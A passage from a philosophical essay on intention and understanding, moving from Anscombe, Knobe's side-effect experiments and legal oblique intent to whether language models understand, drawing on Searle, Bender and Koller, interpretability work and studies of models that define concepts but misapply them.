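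Anscombe's main example is a man pumping water. He moves his arm up and down to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank of a house, and fills the tank with water he knows is contaminated to poison the people who live there. Anscombe holds that he has four intentions but performs one action, which has four descriptions in a definite order. If we ask why he is doing what one description mentions, the next gives his intention in doing it. A prediction such as "I am going to take two powders" expresses an intention if the same question "Why?" applies to it, and "To help me sleep" is the right kind of answer. "I am going to be sick" normally does not express an intention, because the speaker would answer "Why?" by saying what will make him sick.

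Anscombe denies that an intentional action has some extra feature when the person performs it. A man sawing a plank may know that he is sawing but not that the plank belongs to his neighbour. His action is then intentional under the description "sawing a plank" but not under "sawing his neighbour's plank". If an ingredient in his movements or his mind made the action intentional, it would make it intentional under both descriptions. One could reply that the ingredient is a thought, and that a thought can be about a plank without being about the neighbour's plank. That is a fair reply, but it requires the ingredient to represent so much that it could no longer be a simple feeling or act of will.

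Anscombe also says that an account of someone's practical reasoning describes an order, not what goes on psychologically. *Anscombe i la unitat d'Intention* takes practical reasoning to be what unites her three uses of "intention". If this is right, she holds neither that "intention" names one mental process nor that it names a family of cases. She thinks we call actions intentional because they share a place in a structure of questions and answers. The man at the pump need not be thinking about that structure while he pumps.

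Anscombe's account fits intentional action best. It fits less well when someone intends to do something later but never says so. A man who intends to build a squirrel house may never mention it, and then there is no prediction to which the question "Why?" can apply. Anscombe can reply that he would have had an answer if asked, but that leaves open what about him makes this true. Cats raise a different problem, since nobody can ask them anything. Anscombe does ascribe intentions to animals, because we describe their behavior in the same way, as doing one thing in order to do another.

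### No such state in the brain?

Davidson's later theory and Bratman's both treat intentions as states that help cause actions, so one might hope to find them in the brain. Uithol, Burnston and Haselager argue in *Why we may not find intentions in the brain* (2014) that this search rests on a mistake. On the usual conception, an intention to eat an apple is the same whatever the apple's colour and wherever the person is standing. It keeps the same content throughout the action. It also has an identifiable causal role, in that the person would not have reached for the apple without it.

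Researchers have found "intentions" in very different parts of the brain. One study located the intention to move near the midline of the frontal lobe. Another found the intention to add or subtract two numbers further forward and at the sides, and a third found the intention to speak in Broca's area and the parietal lobes. The reported timing of the brain activity also varies, from about a third of a second before the conscious intention, for the readiness potential, to as much as ten seconds before it.

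Uithol and colleagues think that a discrete state, if there is one, should be in the front part of the lateral prefrontal cortex, which helps to control long and complicated actions. They describe experiments in which Joaquín Fuster and his colleagues recorded from more than 300 prefrontal neurons in monkeys that learned to touch a certain colour after hearing a certain tone. Many of the cells responded to the relation between the tone and the colour, which makes them candidates for an intention such as "press red". But their activity kept changing during the task, and different cells were active at different stages. In people, the most forward regions become more active when a task requires more details of the situation, although an abstract intention ought to leave those details out. Uithol and colleagues conclude that many context-sensitive processes control an action together, and that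 none of them is the intention. They concede that it may still be useful to describe the whole as if it contained discrete states.

Uithol and a different group of researchers later tested the claim about context in *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions* (Uithol, Görgen and colleagues, 2023). They asked 26 people to imagine themselves at breakfast or in a supermarket, and analysed their brain scans. A sentence described the situation, for example that they had poured their milk and put the lid back on, and the participants decided whether to open the carton or put it somewhere. The researchers trained a program to tell the two decisions apart from brain activity during a six-second delay, a task in which guessing would be right half the time.

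| Situation in which the program was tested | Correct, across four brain regions |
|---|---|
| Same context, same reason | 54.3–56.2% |
| Different context, same reason | 49.8–51.9% |
| Different context, different reason | 50.1–53.2% |

The program also succeeded when only the reason differed. So the activity that distinguished "open" from "put" at breakfast did not clearly do so in the supermarket. This is what the 2014 argument would lead one to expect, but the evidence is thin. The program was right only 56 per cent of the time, so the signal it found was faint and could easily be present but undetectable in a new setting. The researchers rate the evidence against a context-independent signal as "anecdotal to moderate".

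A defender of Bratman can reply more generally that he defined intentions by what they do, and a state can keep its role while the things that realise it change. A firm's decision to move to Leeds remains the same decision for a year, although different people work on it each month and every document is revised. The monkeys' neurons rule out an intention that is a fixed pattern of firing, but the intention could still be a stable commitment that shifting patterns sustain, and something must explain why the monkey goes on to press red. However, a defender who replies this way can no longer hope to identify the intention by finding one recurring thing in the brain, as the common-mechanism view requires.

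Kalis accepts the evidence but rejects the conception of intention behind it, which she thinks comes from Davidson and his successors rather than from ordinary speakers. Her alternative, based on Wittgenstein, is that when we say Charles intends to go to a party next week, we mean that a certain pattern is present in the world. He buys a gift, keeps the evening free, looks forward to the party and answers questions about it in certain ways. None of these is essential, and if he keeps saying he will go but does nothing about it, there may be no fact of the matter about whether he intends to. The pattern stretches over days and beyond his body, so nobody should expect to find it in a scan. She also denies that the intention causes him to go, and holds that Charles himself brings this about, not a state inside him.

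Kalis's account is close to a cluster view, and it describes well how we judge other people. It works less well for brief intentions. Kalis says that nobody can have an intention for only a very short time, but people do say "For a moment I was going to deceive him". Wittgenstein takes the remark seriously and says that the moment needed a certain history, not that it had to last. Kalis also leaves it unclear why the elements of the pattern go together. If Charles buys the gift *because* he intends to go, his intention seems to explain part of the pattern that is supposed to make it true that he has that intention.

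### What ordinary speakers count as intentional

Both sides in this dispute make claims about the ordinary concept, which psychologists have studied directly. In *The Folk Concept of Intentionality* (1997), Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe first gave people descriptions of 20 actions and other behaviours and asked how intentional each one was. The ratings agreed well, correlating at 0.64 on average between any two people and at 0.80 between any one person and the rest of the group. Supplying a definition of "intentional" made no real difference.

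They then asked other people what it means to do something intentionally. About half mentioned an intention or decision, about four in ten a belief or forethought about the result, roughly a quarter a desire, and roughly a quarter an awareness of what one is doing. Hardly anyone mentioned skill, but Malle and Knobe suspected that people relied on it anyway, and tested this with stories about lucky successes. If a novice at darts wants to hit the triple 20 and does so with his first throw, he has the desire and the intention, but most people would not say that he hit it intentionally.

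In Malle and Knobe's final model, a person intends to do something if he desires a result and believes that the action will lead to it. He does it intentionally if he also has the skill to do it and is aware of doing it. The model looks like a definition with five necessary components, and it explains how intending differs from acting intentionally. But Malle and Knobe assembled it from different people's answers, none of which contained all of it. One would also expect this if people apply the word on several criteria.

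Six years later Knobe found a case that the model doesn't fit. He gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. The second story is the same except that the programme *helps* the environment. Of those who read the first story, 82 per cent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 per cent of those who read the second said that he helped it intentionally. Knobe got a similar result (77 and 30 per cent) from 42 people with a story about a lieutenant whose order moves soldiers into or out of the line of fire.

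The finding has replicated very well. In 2018 a large replication project, Many Labs 2, gave the chairman case to nearly 8,000 people in many countries. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement that he acted intentionally was about 5.3 for the harm and 2.2 for the help, a larger difference than in the original study.

Anscombe had described a similar man in a version of the pump example. He knows that the water is poisonous but says "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job". She holds that this kind of answer does not show that he poisoned the inhabitants intentionally, though she also doubts that he can settle what he intends just by saying so. Most of the people in the park would apparently disagree with her about the poisoning.

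Kalis cites Knobe's result as showing that people say the chairman "intended" to harm the environment, but Knobe had asked whether he harmed it *intentionally*. When Knobe asked about both in 2004, most people again said the harm was intentional, but fewer than a third said it was the chairman's *intention* to harm the environment. Ordinary speakers thus separate two of Anscombe's uses, as Bratman did with the video games.

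Some psychologists think that people call the harm intentional because they want to blame the chairman, which would make the effect a mistake and not part of the concept. Richard Holton argued in 2010 that the judgments differ because the chairman relates differently to a norm in each story. Someone who knowingly breaks a rule breaks it intentionally, even if he has no interest in the rule. But to *follow* a rule intentionally, he has to be guided by it. The chairman who happens to help the environment is like the driver who turned left at the sign because he lived down that road. Holton's account explains the asymmetry well without attributing it to bias, but it implies that people use different tests for breaking a norm and keeping one.

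Individuals also differ in ways the averages don't show. Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski gave both stories to the same people in 2007. Roughly a third called both side effects intentional, a third called neither intentional, and only the remaining third showed Knobe's pattern. Those who called both intentional tended to explain that the chairman knew what would happen, while those who called neither intentional tended to say that he wasn't aiming at it.

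In *Intentional Action: Two-and-a-Half Folk Concepts?* (2008), Fiery Cushman and Alfred Mele gave many people short stories that varied whether a person wanted a result, whether he expected it, and whether it was morally bad. They suggest that some people have a concept of intentional action that requires only foreseeing the result, while others have one that also requires wanting it. The "half" is an exception that many in the second group make for morally bad results, which they count as intentional even if the person only foresaw them.

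This is the best evidence in the section for a several-concepts view, but it can also be read as support for a cluster view. If two people have different concepts, they aren't disagreeing about the chairman, just as two people who use "bank" for different things aren't disagreeing about banks. Yet someone who says the harm was intentional usually thinks he is contradicting someone who says it wasn't. On a cluster view, they share a concept with two criteria, knowledge and aim, which nearly always go together, and they differ about which one decides when the criteria conflict. It is hard to tell these possibilities apart with questionnaires.

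### Direct and oblique intent

Courts have to decide whether someone acted with intention, because a murder conviction may depend on it. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, note that common-law countries have often left "intent" undefined and relied on jurors to share a concept of it. They quote the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition of direct intent, on which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if he wants it, believes that his action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Duff's test for direct intent is whether the person would regard his action as a failure if the result did not occur.

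By this test, a man who blows up an aeroplane to collect the insurance on its cargo intends to destroy the cargo but not to kill the crew. If the crew survived, he would not have failed, and he might even be relieved. Lawyers say he has oblique intent to kill them, since he knows their deaths are virtually certain. Jeremy Bentham introduced the distinction between direct and oblique intent in the eighteenth century. On the ordinary criteria, the man's case is like that of Knobe's chairman, except that the harm is worse.

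English judges took several decisions to settle where oblique intent begins. In *Woollin* (1998), a man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution did not claim that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury that they could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this test was too broad and substituted a conviction for manslaughter. If a defendant did not aim to cause death or serious injury, a jury may find that he intended it only if his act was virtually certain to cause it and he knew this.

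The judges placed this boundary where they thought murder should end and manslaughter begin. They did not find it by examining intentions more closely, since a very high probability differs from virtual certainty only in degree. They have also used a narrower criterion when the wider one would have been unjust. In 1947 the Court of Criminal Appeal quashed the conviction of Steane, who had broadcast for the Germans during the war because they threatened to send his family to a concentration camp. He must have known that his broadcasts would help the enemy, but the offence required an intent to do so, and the court accepted that he might have intended only to save his family.

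The American Law Institute went further in its Model Penal Code of 1962 and divided the ordinary idea into "purposely" and "knowingly". The definition of each offence can then require one or the other. Under the Code, either is enough for murder, so the man who bombs the aeroplane for the insurance money is a murderer even though he didn't aim at anyone's death. But an accomplice must act with the purpose of promoting the crime. So a shopkeeper who sells a rifle knowing that the customer will commit murder with it, but who cares only about the sale, is not an accomplice.

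## Understanding in language models

Nobody has the authority to decide whether a language model understands what people type into it, in the way that legislators can define "knowingly" in a criminal code. Suppose someone gives a model the series 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and it writes 41, states the formula and explains why no even number will appear. People who agree that it did all this may still disagree about whether it understands the series, and they would try to settle the question in different ways.

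On the single-process view, a model's answers are at best a sign of understanding, and we have to find out whether the model lacks an ingredient that B had when he called out. Common-mechanism theorists would examine the model's internals and compare what produces its answers with what produces ours. On the cluster view, we would list what the model can and can't do. It might continue the series and spot a misprint but fail to use the rule in a new problem. That list is a complete answer unless we have a purpose for which one item is decisive. A several-concepts theorist would first ask whether we mean understanding how the series goes on or understanding why. If the ordinary use of "understanding" doesn't settle whether the word applies to models, we have to decide whether to extend it. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and this difference in usage didn't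 come from a discovery about submarines.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that machines lack an ingredient of understanding comes from the American philosopher John Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in sheets of Chinese writing, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass out in reply. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and some questions about it, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, which he does understand.

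Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because he could run any program for Chinese and still not understand a word. He still believed a machine could think, since he regarded the brain as one. He thought brains have causal powers that give thoughts their "intentionality", the property of being about something, and that no machine gets these powers merely by running a program.

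Some critics replied that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rulebook and paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol means "hamburger". Others suggested putting the program in a robot with a camera, and Searle answered that the camera would only send the man more symbols.

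His first answer is less decisive than it looks, because we are picturing a man with a thick book. Llama 3.3, a 2024 language model, has 70 billion adjustable numbers and performs roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it produces. At one operation a second, the man would take more than 4,000 years to begin his first reply. Our confident judgement about the man with the book may not apply to a process on that scale.

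The man in Searle's Chinese room surely doesn't understand Chinese. He also couldn't tell an English friend what the story was about, or fetch a hamburger if someone asked for one in Chinese. He meets one criterion for understanding, correct written answers, and fails most of the others, so we can deny that he understands without supposing that a hidden ingredient is missing. The argument may therefore not extend to current models, which can translate the story and describe a photograph of a hamburger. Searle would dismiss these abilities as more handling of symbols, but on the cluster view they count toward understanding.

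### The octopus

Forty years later, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good enough at finding patterns to learn to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

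Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of words cannot learn meaning, which they defined as a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, usually about something outside language. In their thought experiment, an octopus intercepts messages between two people, A and B, learns the patterns in them, and begins replying to A in B's place. It can manage small talk, and when A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can send the sort of praise that B used to send. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller thought that the octopus would not know how to answer, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

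The story contains both a prediction and a principle. Bender and Koller tried the bear request on GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got useless replies. Later in 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen tried it on the larger GPT-3 and got fairly sensible ones. Models now handle such requests routinely. The octopus had listened to only two people, but GPT-3 had trained on text from millions, some of whom knew about bears. Many later models have also trained on images, so they no longer learn from words alone.

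One can keep the principle and say that the model gives good advice without grasping its meaning. But the octopus's failure to give useful advice about the bear was supposed to show what it lacked. Without such a failure, the argument rests almost entirely on the definition of meaning.

### Machines in the *Investigations*

Wittgenstein discussed thinking machines before anyone had built a computer that could hold a conversation. In the Blue Book he says that the sentence "A machine thinks" seems nonsensical, as if someone had asked what colour the number 3 is. He says this is the trouble with the sentence, rather than that we don't yet know of a machine that could think.

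Wittgenstein is more careful in sections 359 and 360 of the *Investigations*. In section 359 he asks whether a machine could think or be in pain, and whether we should call the human body such a machine, since it surely comes as close as possible to being one. In section 360 he considers the objection that a machine surely can't think, and says this is not an empirical statement. He writes that we say only of a human being and "what is like one" that it thinks, though we also say it of dolls and perhaps of ghosts. He ends by telling us to regard the word "think" as an instrument.

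If "a machine surely cannot think" isn't an empirical statement, as Wittgenstein says in the *Philosophical Investigations*, nobody can confirm it by opening a machine and failing to find some ingredient. A language model is like a human being in what it writes but in almost nothing else, and Wittgenstein doesn't tell us which likeness matters. Children also say that a doll is thinking, but they know they are pretending. His remark that we should regard the word "think" as an instrument suggests asking what we need the word for.

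Followers of Wittgenstein have drawn opposite conclusions. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that words have sense only within shared practices in which people hold one another to what they say. When a person tells you that a bridge is safe, you can challenge her, and she may have to give reasons, take it back or accept blame. When a model produces the same sentence, only people judge whether it is correct and answer for it, and it counts as advice only if somebody treats it as advice. Fenoglio holds that this is true however capable the model is, because it lacks a position in the practice and no behaviour could be evidence that it has one. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

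This argument works better for words such as "promise" and "testify" than for "understand". A two-year-old who comes when her father says "Come here" understands him, although nobody holds her to commitments. The argument also cannot explain why one model should seem to understand a contract better than another, since neither model has any standing.

Other philosophers draw on Wittgenstein to argue that competent use is enough to meet the criteria for understanding. He denied that the parrot or the feeling of relief was enough for understanding the series, but he based this on the circumstances and what else the speaker could do, never on a further inner process. On this view, a model that continues the series, corrects A's misprint and explains the rule to a beginner has done what we ask of B. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, who had attended Wittgenstein's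 lectures, predicted that by the end of the century one would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". He expected the use of the word "thinking" to change as machines improved.

One good objection to judging understanding by competent use alone comes from section 350 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. He imagines someone who claims to know what "It's five o'clock on the sun" means, because it means that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock here. But we tell the time by the sun's position in our sky, so the phrase has no clear meaning when applied to the sun itself. "The model understands just as we do" may also apply familiar words where they have no clear meaning. The comparison is only partly fair, though, since we can't use a sundial on the sun but can give a model most of our ordinary tests of understanding.

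The philosopher Ned Block made the other objection in 1981. He imagined a machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, that stores a sensible reply to every possible stretch of conversation up to some length and looks up each one. It would converse as well as anyone but have no intelligence. No one could build it, because there are too many possible conversations, but the example still shows that we care how the answers are produced, as we did with the man who recited a Russian sentence from memory.

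### Looking inside

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that language models are not Blockheads. Their evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, which reconstructs the computations inside trained networks. They assume that understanding is the grasp of connections, citing Wittgenstein's phrase "seeing connections" and later theories of how things hang together. They then distinguish three kinds of understanding in models and tie each to a mechanism.

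The most basic kind of understanding is conceptual, which means connecting different appearances of the same thing. The Golden Gate Bridge may appear in a model's input as "San Francisco's most famous landmark", as a phrase in Japanese or as a photograph. The model connects these through a "feature", a pattern of activity that stands for one thing or property. The activity of one layer of a network is a long list of numbers, one for each unit, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space, and the further the point lies in the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction, the more strongly the network represents the bridge. If directions may overlap slightly, the space can hold far more features than it has dimensions, which is why most units take part in several features. To separate the features, researchers train a second network to rebuild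 the activity from as few of them as possible.

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz describe several tests that it passed. Descriptions of the bridge in different languages activated it, and so did pictures. Other bridges and landmarks sometimes activated it weakly, but only the Golden Gate Bridge produced its highest activity, so it wasn't just a feature for bridges in general. It also affected what the model wrote. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

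That reply is false, and Beckmann and Queloz take this as a reason to call the feature a concept, because concepts can be misapplied. Some philosophers hold that a state represents a thing if a selection process, such as training, has given it that function. This is plausible, but the researchers' interference caused the mistake, so it shows more clearly that the feature affects the model's replies than that the model erred by its own standards. Researchers also still dispute how reliably the second network finds features the model uses, and one group obtained apparently meaningful features from networks that had never been trained.

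The next kind, state-of-the-world understanding, is connecting features that happen to be related in the world. Models do this mainly in layers that process one word at a time. In a simplified example, strong activity in the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature activates the "in San Francisco" feature through a connection that training has strengthened.

The world also changes, and a model that stored only fixed facts couldn't track those changes. Beckmann and Queloz therefore discuss Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on written records of the board game Othello. The network was never given a board or the rules, and a single move can flip many discs, but it learned to produce legal moves, even after an opening that the researchers had left out of its training. They trained a separate program to work out the position from the network's activity, and it got as few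 as 1.7 per cent of the squares wrong. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a much simpler program could work out the position if it labelled discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

A program might be able to work out the position from the network's activity even if the network doesn't use this information, so both groups altered the activity that represented a disc. The network then produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is very good evidence that it keeps track of the game. It does so less consistently near the end, when few squares are left and it seems to rely on simpler rules of thumb.

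### Grokking

Beckmann and Queloz call the highest kind principled understanding. A model has it when it stops relying on separate facts and uses a principle that connects them. The mechanism is a "circuit", a part of the network that carries out one general calculation. Their main example is again a small network, which Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, where the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13.

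The researchers trained the network on some of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training sums right but nearly all the others wrong, so it had evidently memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its score on the test sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a late improvement "grokking", after a word for deep understanding in a novel by Robert Heinlein.

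Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It treats each number as a turn around a circle, with 113 steps to the full 360 degrees. The number 55 is a turn of 175.2 degrees and 71 is a turn of 226.2. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which is one full circle and 41.4 degrees over, and 41.4 degrees is 13 steps. The network never has to subtract 113, because the circle does it. It stores each turn as a sine and a cosine, and combines them by a formula from school trigonometry:

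cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

For 55 and 71 this gives (−0.997 × −0.692) − (0.083 × −0.722) = 0.750, which is the cosine of 41.4 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbour 14 scores 0.998, so one circle hardly separates them. The network separates them more clearly by using five circles on which the numbers go round at different speeds. The table shows the principle with three speeds that are easy to follow.

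| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | Normal speed | Twice as fast | Twenty times as fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.443 | 2.44 |
| 70 | −1.000 | 0.998 | 0.849 | 0.85 |

The fast circle separates 13 from 14. The faster circles also give high scores to some distant wrong answers, such as 70, and the slow circle rules those out.

The network changed more gradually than its test score did. The researchers switched off either the circuit or everything else at different points in training, and found that the circuit had been growing for a long time alongside the memorised sums. The penalty they had set on large connection strengths then gradually removed the memorised material. No particular sum was the first one the network really added, just as no particular word is the first one a pupil really reads.

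The circuit is not a lookup table, and it gives correct answers to sums the network has never met. Beckmann and Queloz say that it functionally satisfies the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding, including the abilities that Hills describes. This claim is too strong, because the network can't follow or give an explanation and can only output a number from 0 to 112. It also can't add modulo 114. We would hesitate to say that a pupil with exactly these abilities understood why the sums have the answers they do.

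Language models also contain circuits, such as those for planning lines of verse and comparing numbers. Beckmann and Queloz call this "crystallised" understanding, which is fixed once training ends, and distinguish it from "fluid" understanding, the ability to find a new principle on the spot. They thought models were weak at the fluid kind and cited the ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few pictures. This judgement is now dated, since newer models score much higher on the original puzzles.

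### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz also found that a language model rarely uses one mechanism for one task, which fits awkwardly with their starting point. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 uses one path that starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and favours sports in general, and another that starts from the name and favours basketball. As described earlier, a model also uses two paths to add 36 and 59. Even Othello-GPT supplements its representation of the board with cruder rules, such as favouring edge squares late in the game.

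These mechanisms range from general circuits to memorised text, and nothing seems to coordinate them overall. Other mechanisms can override the better ones. For example, researchers found a circuit in language models that tests whether an argument is logically valid. But the models were less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about apples and fruit, because other mechanisms respond to how plausible the sentences are. Beckmann and Queloz compare the model to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and seldom consult one another. They conclude that we shouldn't trust a model as we trust a person who explains many things by a few principles, because a model's success doesn't show which mechanisms produced it.

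The simple common-mechanism view does badly here, as it did with the two routes for reading aloud, because a feature, a strengthened connection between two features and a circuit for adding angles are different kinds of mechanism. All three connect things, and "understanding" could refer to that, but Beckmann and Queloz assumed this at the outset rather than discovering it. This criterion also excludes too little, since Blockhead connects every question with its answer. To exclude Blockhead, we have to say which connections matter, probably by asking what a system can do with them, such as handle new cases.

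The evidence fits the cluster view and the several-concepts view much better than the single-process view. On the several-concepts view, the three kinds of understanding are separate concepts, so a model can have one and lack another, though the boundaries between them may not be sharp. On the cluster view, they are all grounds for applying the same word, so we can say that a model understands addition in some respects and not in others.

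### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it, without examining the models' internals. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, said that it didn't. The paper calls such failures "potemkins", after the sham villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

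Mancoridis and colleagues start from a theory of why examinations work. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every relevant text as an instance of the concept or not. For the concept of a haiku, the relevant texts are all the poems that might be haikus. An examiner can't test a pupil on every poem, but people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways, such as thinking that the lines have five, eight and five syllables instead of five, seven and five. The examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions, called a keystone, that only a person with the correct interpretation would get entirely right. If models can misunderstand haikus in ways that people never do, a model might answer every question in the keystone correctly and still have the wrong interpretation.

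They tested this with 32 concepts: 12 from literature, 9 from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy (continuing something only because of what one has already spent on it). They used seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since overtaken all seven. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The table gives the failures on concepts that a model had defined correctly.

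| Task | Failures, all models | Best and worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an instance of the concept | about 28% (guessing would give 50%) | 24% and 33% |
| Produce an instance that meets extra conditions | 40% | 23% and 62% |
| Change an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance | 40% | 29% and 52% |

They also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation to judge whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time. The more recent o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, contradicted itself less than 2 per cent of the time.

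The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* makes several fair criticisms. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on the first task, so that 1 would mean guessing, and published the result as 0.55. This makes the failures look worse to a hasty reader. For the biases, they used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and psychologists hired online decided which biases the posts showed. Such questions probably don't always have one right answer. The blog post points out that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes, but they didn't give the tasks to any people, so we don't know how large the gap between defining and applying concepts is in humans.

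To address the worry that one definition is too little evidence of understanding, they simulated an examiner who also requires several correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept. They found that the model's later answers improved only modestly.

Some of the failures may also come from the way language models receive text. It is split into chunks that are often longer than a letter or a syllable, which makes it hard for them to count syllables or recognize rhymes. Someone deaf from birth might define rhyme perfectly and be unable to say whether "cough" rhymes with "through", and we wouldn't call his definition a sham. The way text is split can't explain the failures in game theory, though.

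### The same gap in newer models

No one seems to have repeated the study on 2026 models, but several papers report a similar gap between knowing and applying. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), models had to work out the rules of an unfamiliar physical world and then rewrite them in a form they could use. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of five trials, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. In both its failures, Claude stated a rule correctly and then dropped or distorted it in the rewriting. GPT-5.5 got every individual rule right, but in three trials its rules were repetitive or badly connected as a set. Five trials are far too few to rank the models, but they show that the models failed at different points.

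*Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) tested models in the video game Minecraft, where they had to discover how something worked and then use it. Without help, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 21 to 26 per cent of attempts. With the most help, they succeeded in 59 to 64 per cent. The paper attributes the remaining failures to difficulty applying what the models knew, but this may be too broad, since those failures would also include any with other causes.

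*KLEAR* (2026) is better designed to separate a lack of knowledge from a failure to apply it, because its questions require the same knowledge but vary in how hard that knowledge is to apply. For three Korean models, the share of failures due to application rose from 37 per cent on the easiest questions to 77 per cent on the hardest. When the researchers supplied the knowledge, eight models still got between 6 and 37 per cent of the hardest questions wrong. Also telling the models how to apply the knowledge raised their scores by 3 to 15 points.

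So the gap has not disappeared, though these tests are harder than recognising a haiku and don't allow a direct comparison with 2025. People would also find questions harder the more they had to apply a concept. But failing at easy uses of a concept after explaining it well would be peculiar to machines.

### Criteria that separate

We judge whether someone understands what a haiku is by whether she can define it, recognise one, write one and correct a faulty one. These are different abilities, and the meaning of the word "understand" doesn't guarantee that someone who has one has the others. They usually go together in people because of how people learn. A child typically comes across a few haikus, counts the syllables, tries to write one and hears what is wrong with it, and the definition sums up what she has practised. She also has a poor memory for sentences that mean nothing to her,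 so learning to define 32 concepts without being able to use any of them would be hard and of little benefit to her.

A language model learns under different conditions than a person does. Its training text contains many definitions of a haiku in nearly the same words, and it can store an enormous amount of text, so it may learn to produce the definition long before it can reliably count syllables. If Beckmann and Queloz are right that a model relies on many separate mechanisms, different ones may produce the definition and the poem, with little to keep them consistent. A change that would be trivial for a person can then affect the model's answers. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a study of 11 models in which reordering the answers to multiple-choice questions could affect their scores.

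Wittgenstein anticipated the general point in section 142 of the *Investigations*. We price a piece of cheese by weighing it, and this procedure would lose its point if pieces of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason, even if the scale worked perfectly. An examination similarly relies on a regularity among people. The examiner tests two or three abilities and infers the rest, so for her a good definition is also a symptom, in Wittgenstein's sense, of being able to use the concept. Her inference rests on long experience with human pupils, which is weak evidence about a system that learned in another way.

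These abilities don't always go together in people either. The patient WLP read "hyena" aloud without knowing what it was, and Yale students who used zips every day couldn't explain how they work. But we know roughly how common such gaps are in people and where to expect them. We still have to find this out for models, and probably again for each new kind of model, since o3-mini contradicted itself much less than GPT-4o. If the abilities go together in some future models, the old examinations will be informative about those models too.

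Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model that can define a haiku but can't write one has only an illusion of understanding. Yet many poets who write good haikus would struggle to define one, and nobody calls their understanding an illusion. We evidently give more weight to using a concept than to defining it, which is reasonable, since we normally want to understand a concept so that we can use it. When a model meets one criterion but not the other, describing what it did is more informative than saying that it does or doesn't understand haikus.

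Which criterion matters depends on what the model is for. A teacher who wants an explanation of the sunk cost fallacy for a worksheet can rely on a model that defines it well, even if the model often fails to recognise the fallacy in a stranger's complaint about his girlfriend. A hospital that wants a model to notice dangerous drug combinations in patients' notes should test it on old notes in which doctors have already found such combinations and count how many it misses, rather than rely on its mark in a pharmacology exam.

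## Definitions of intention for artificial systems

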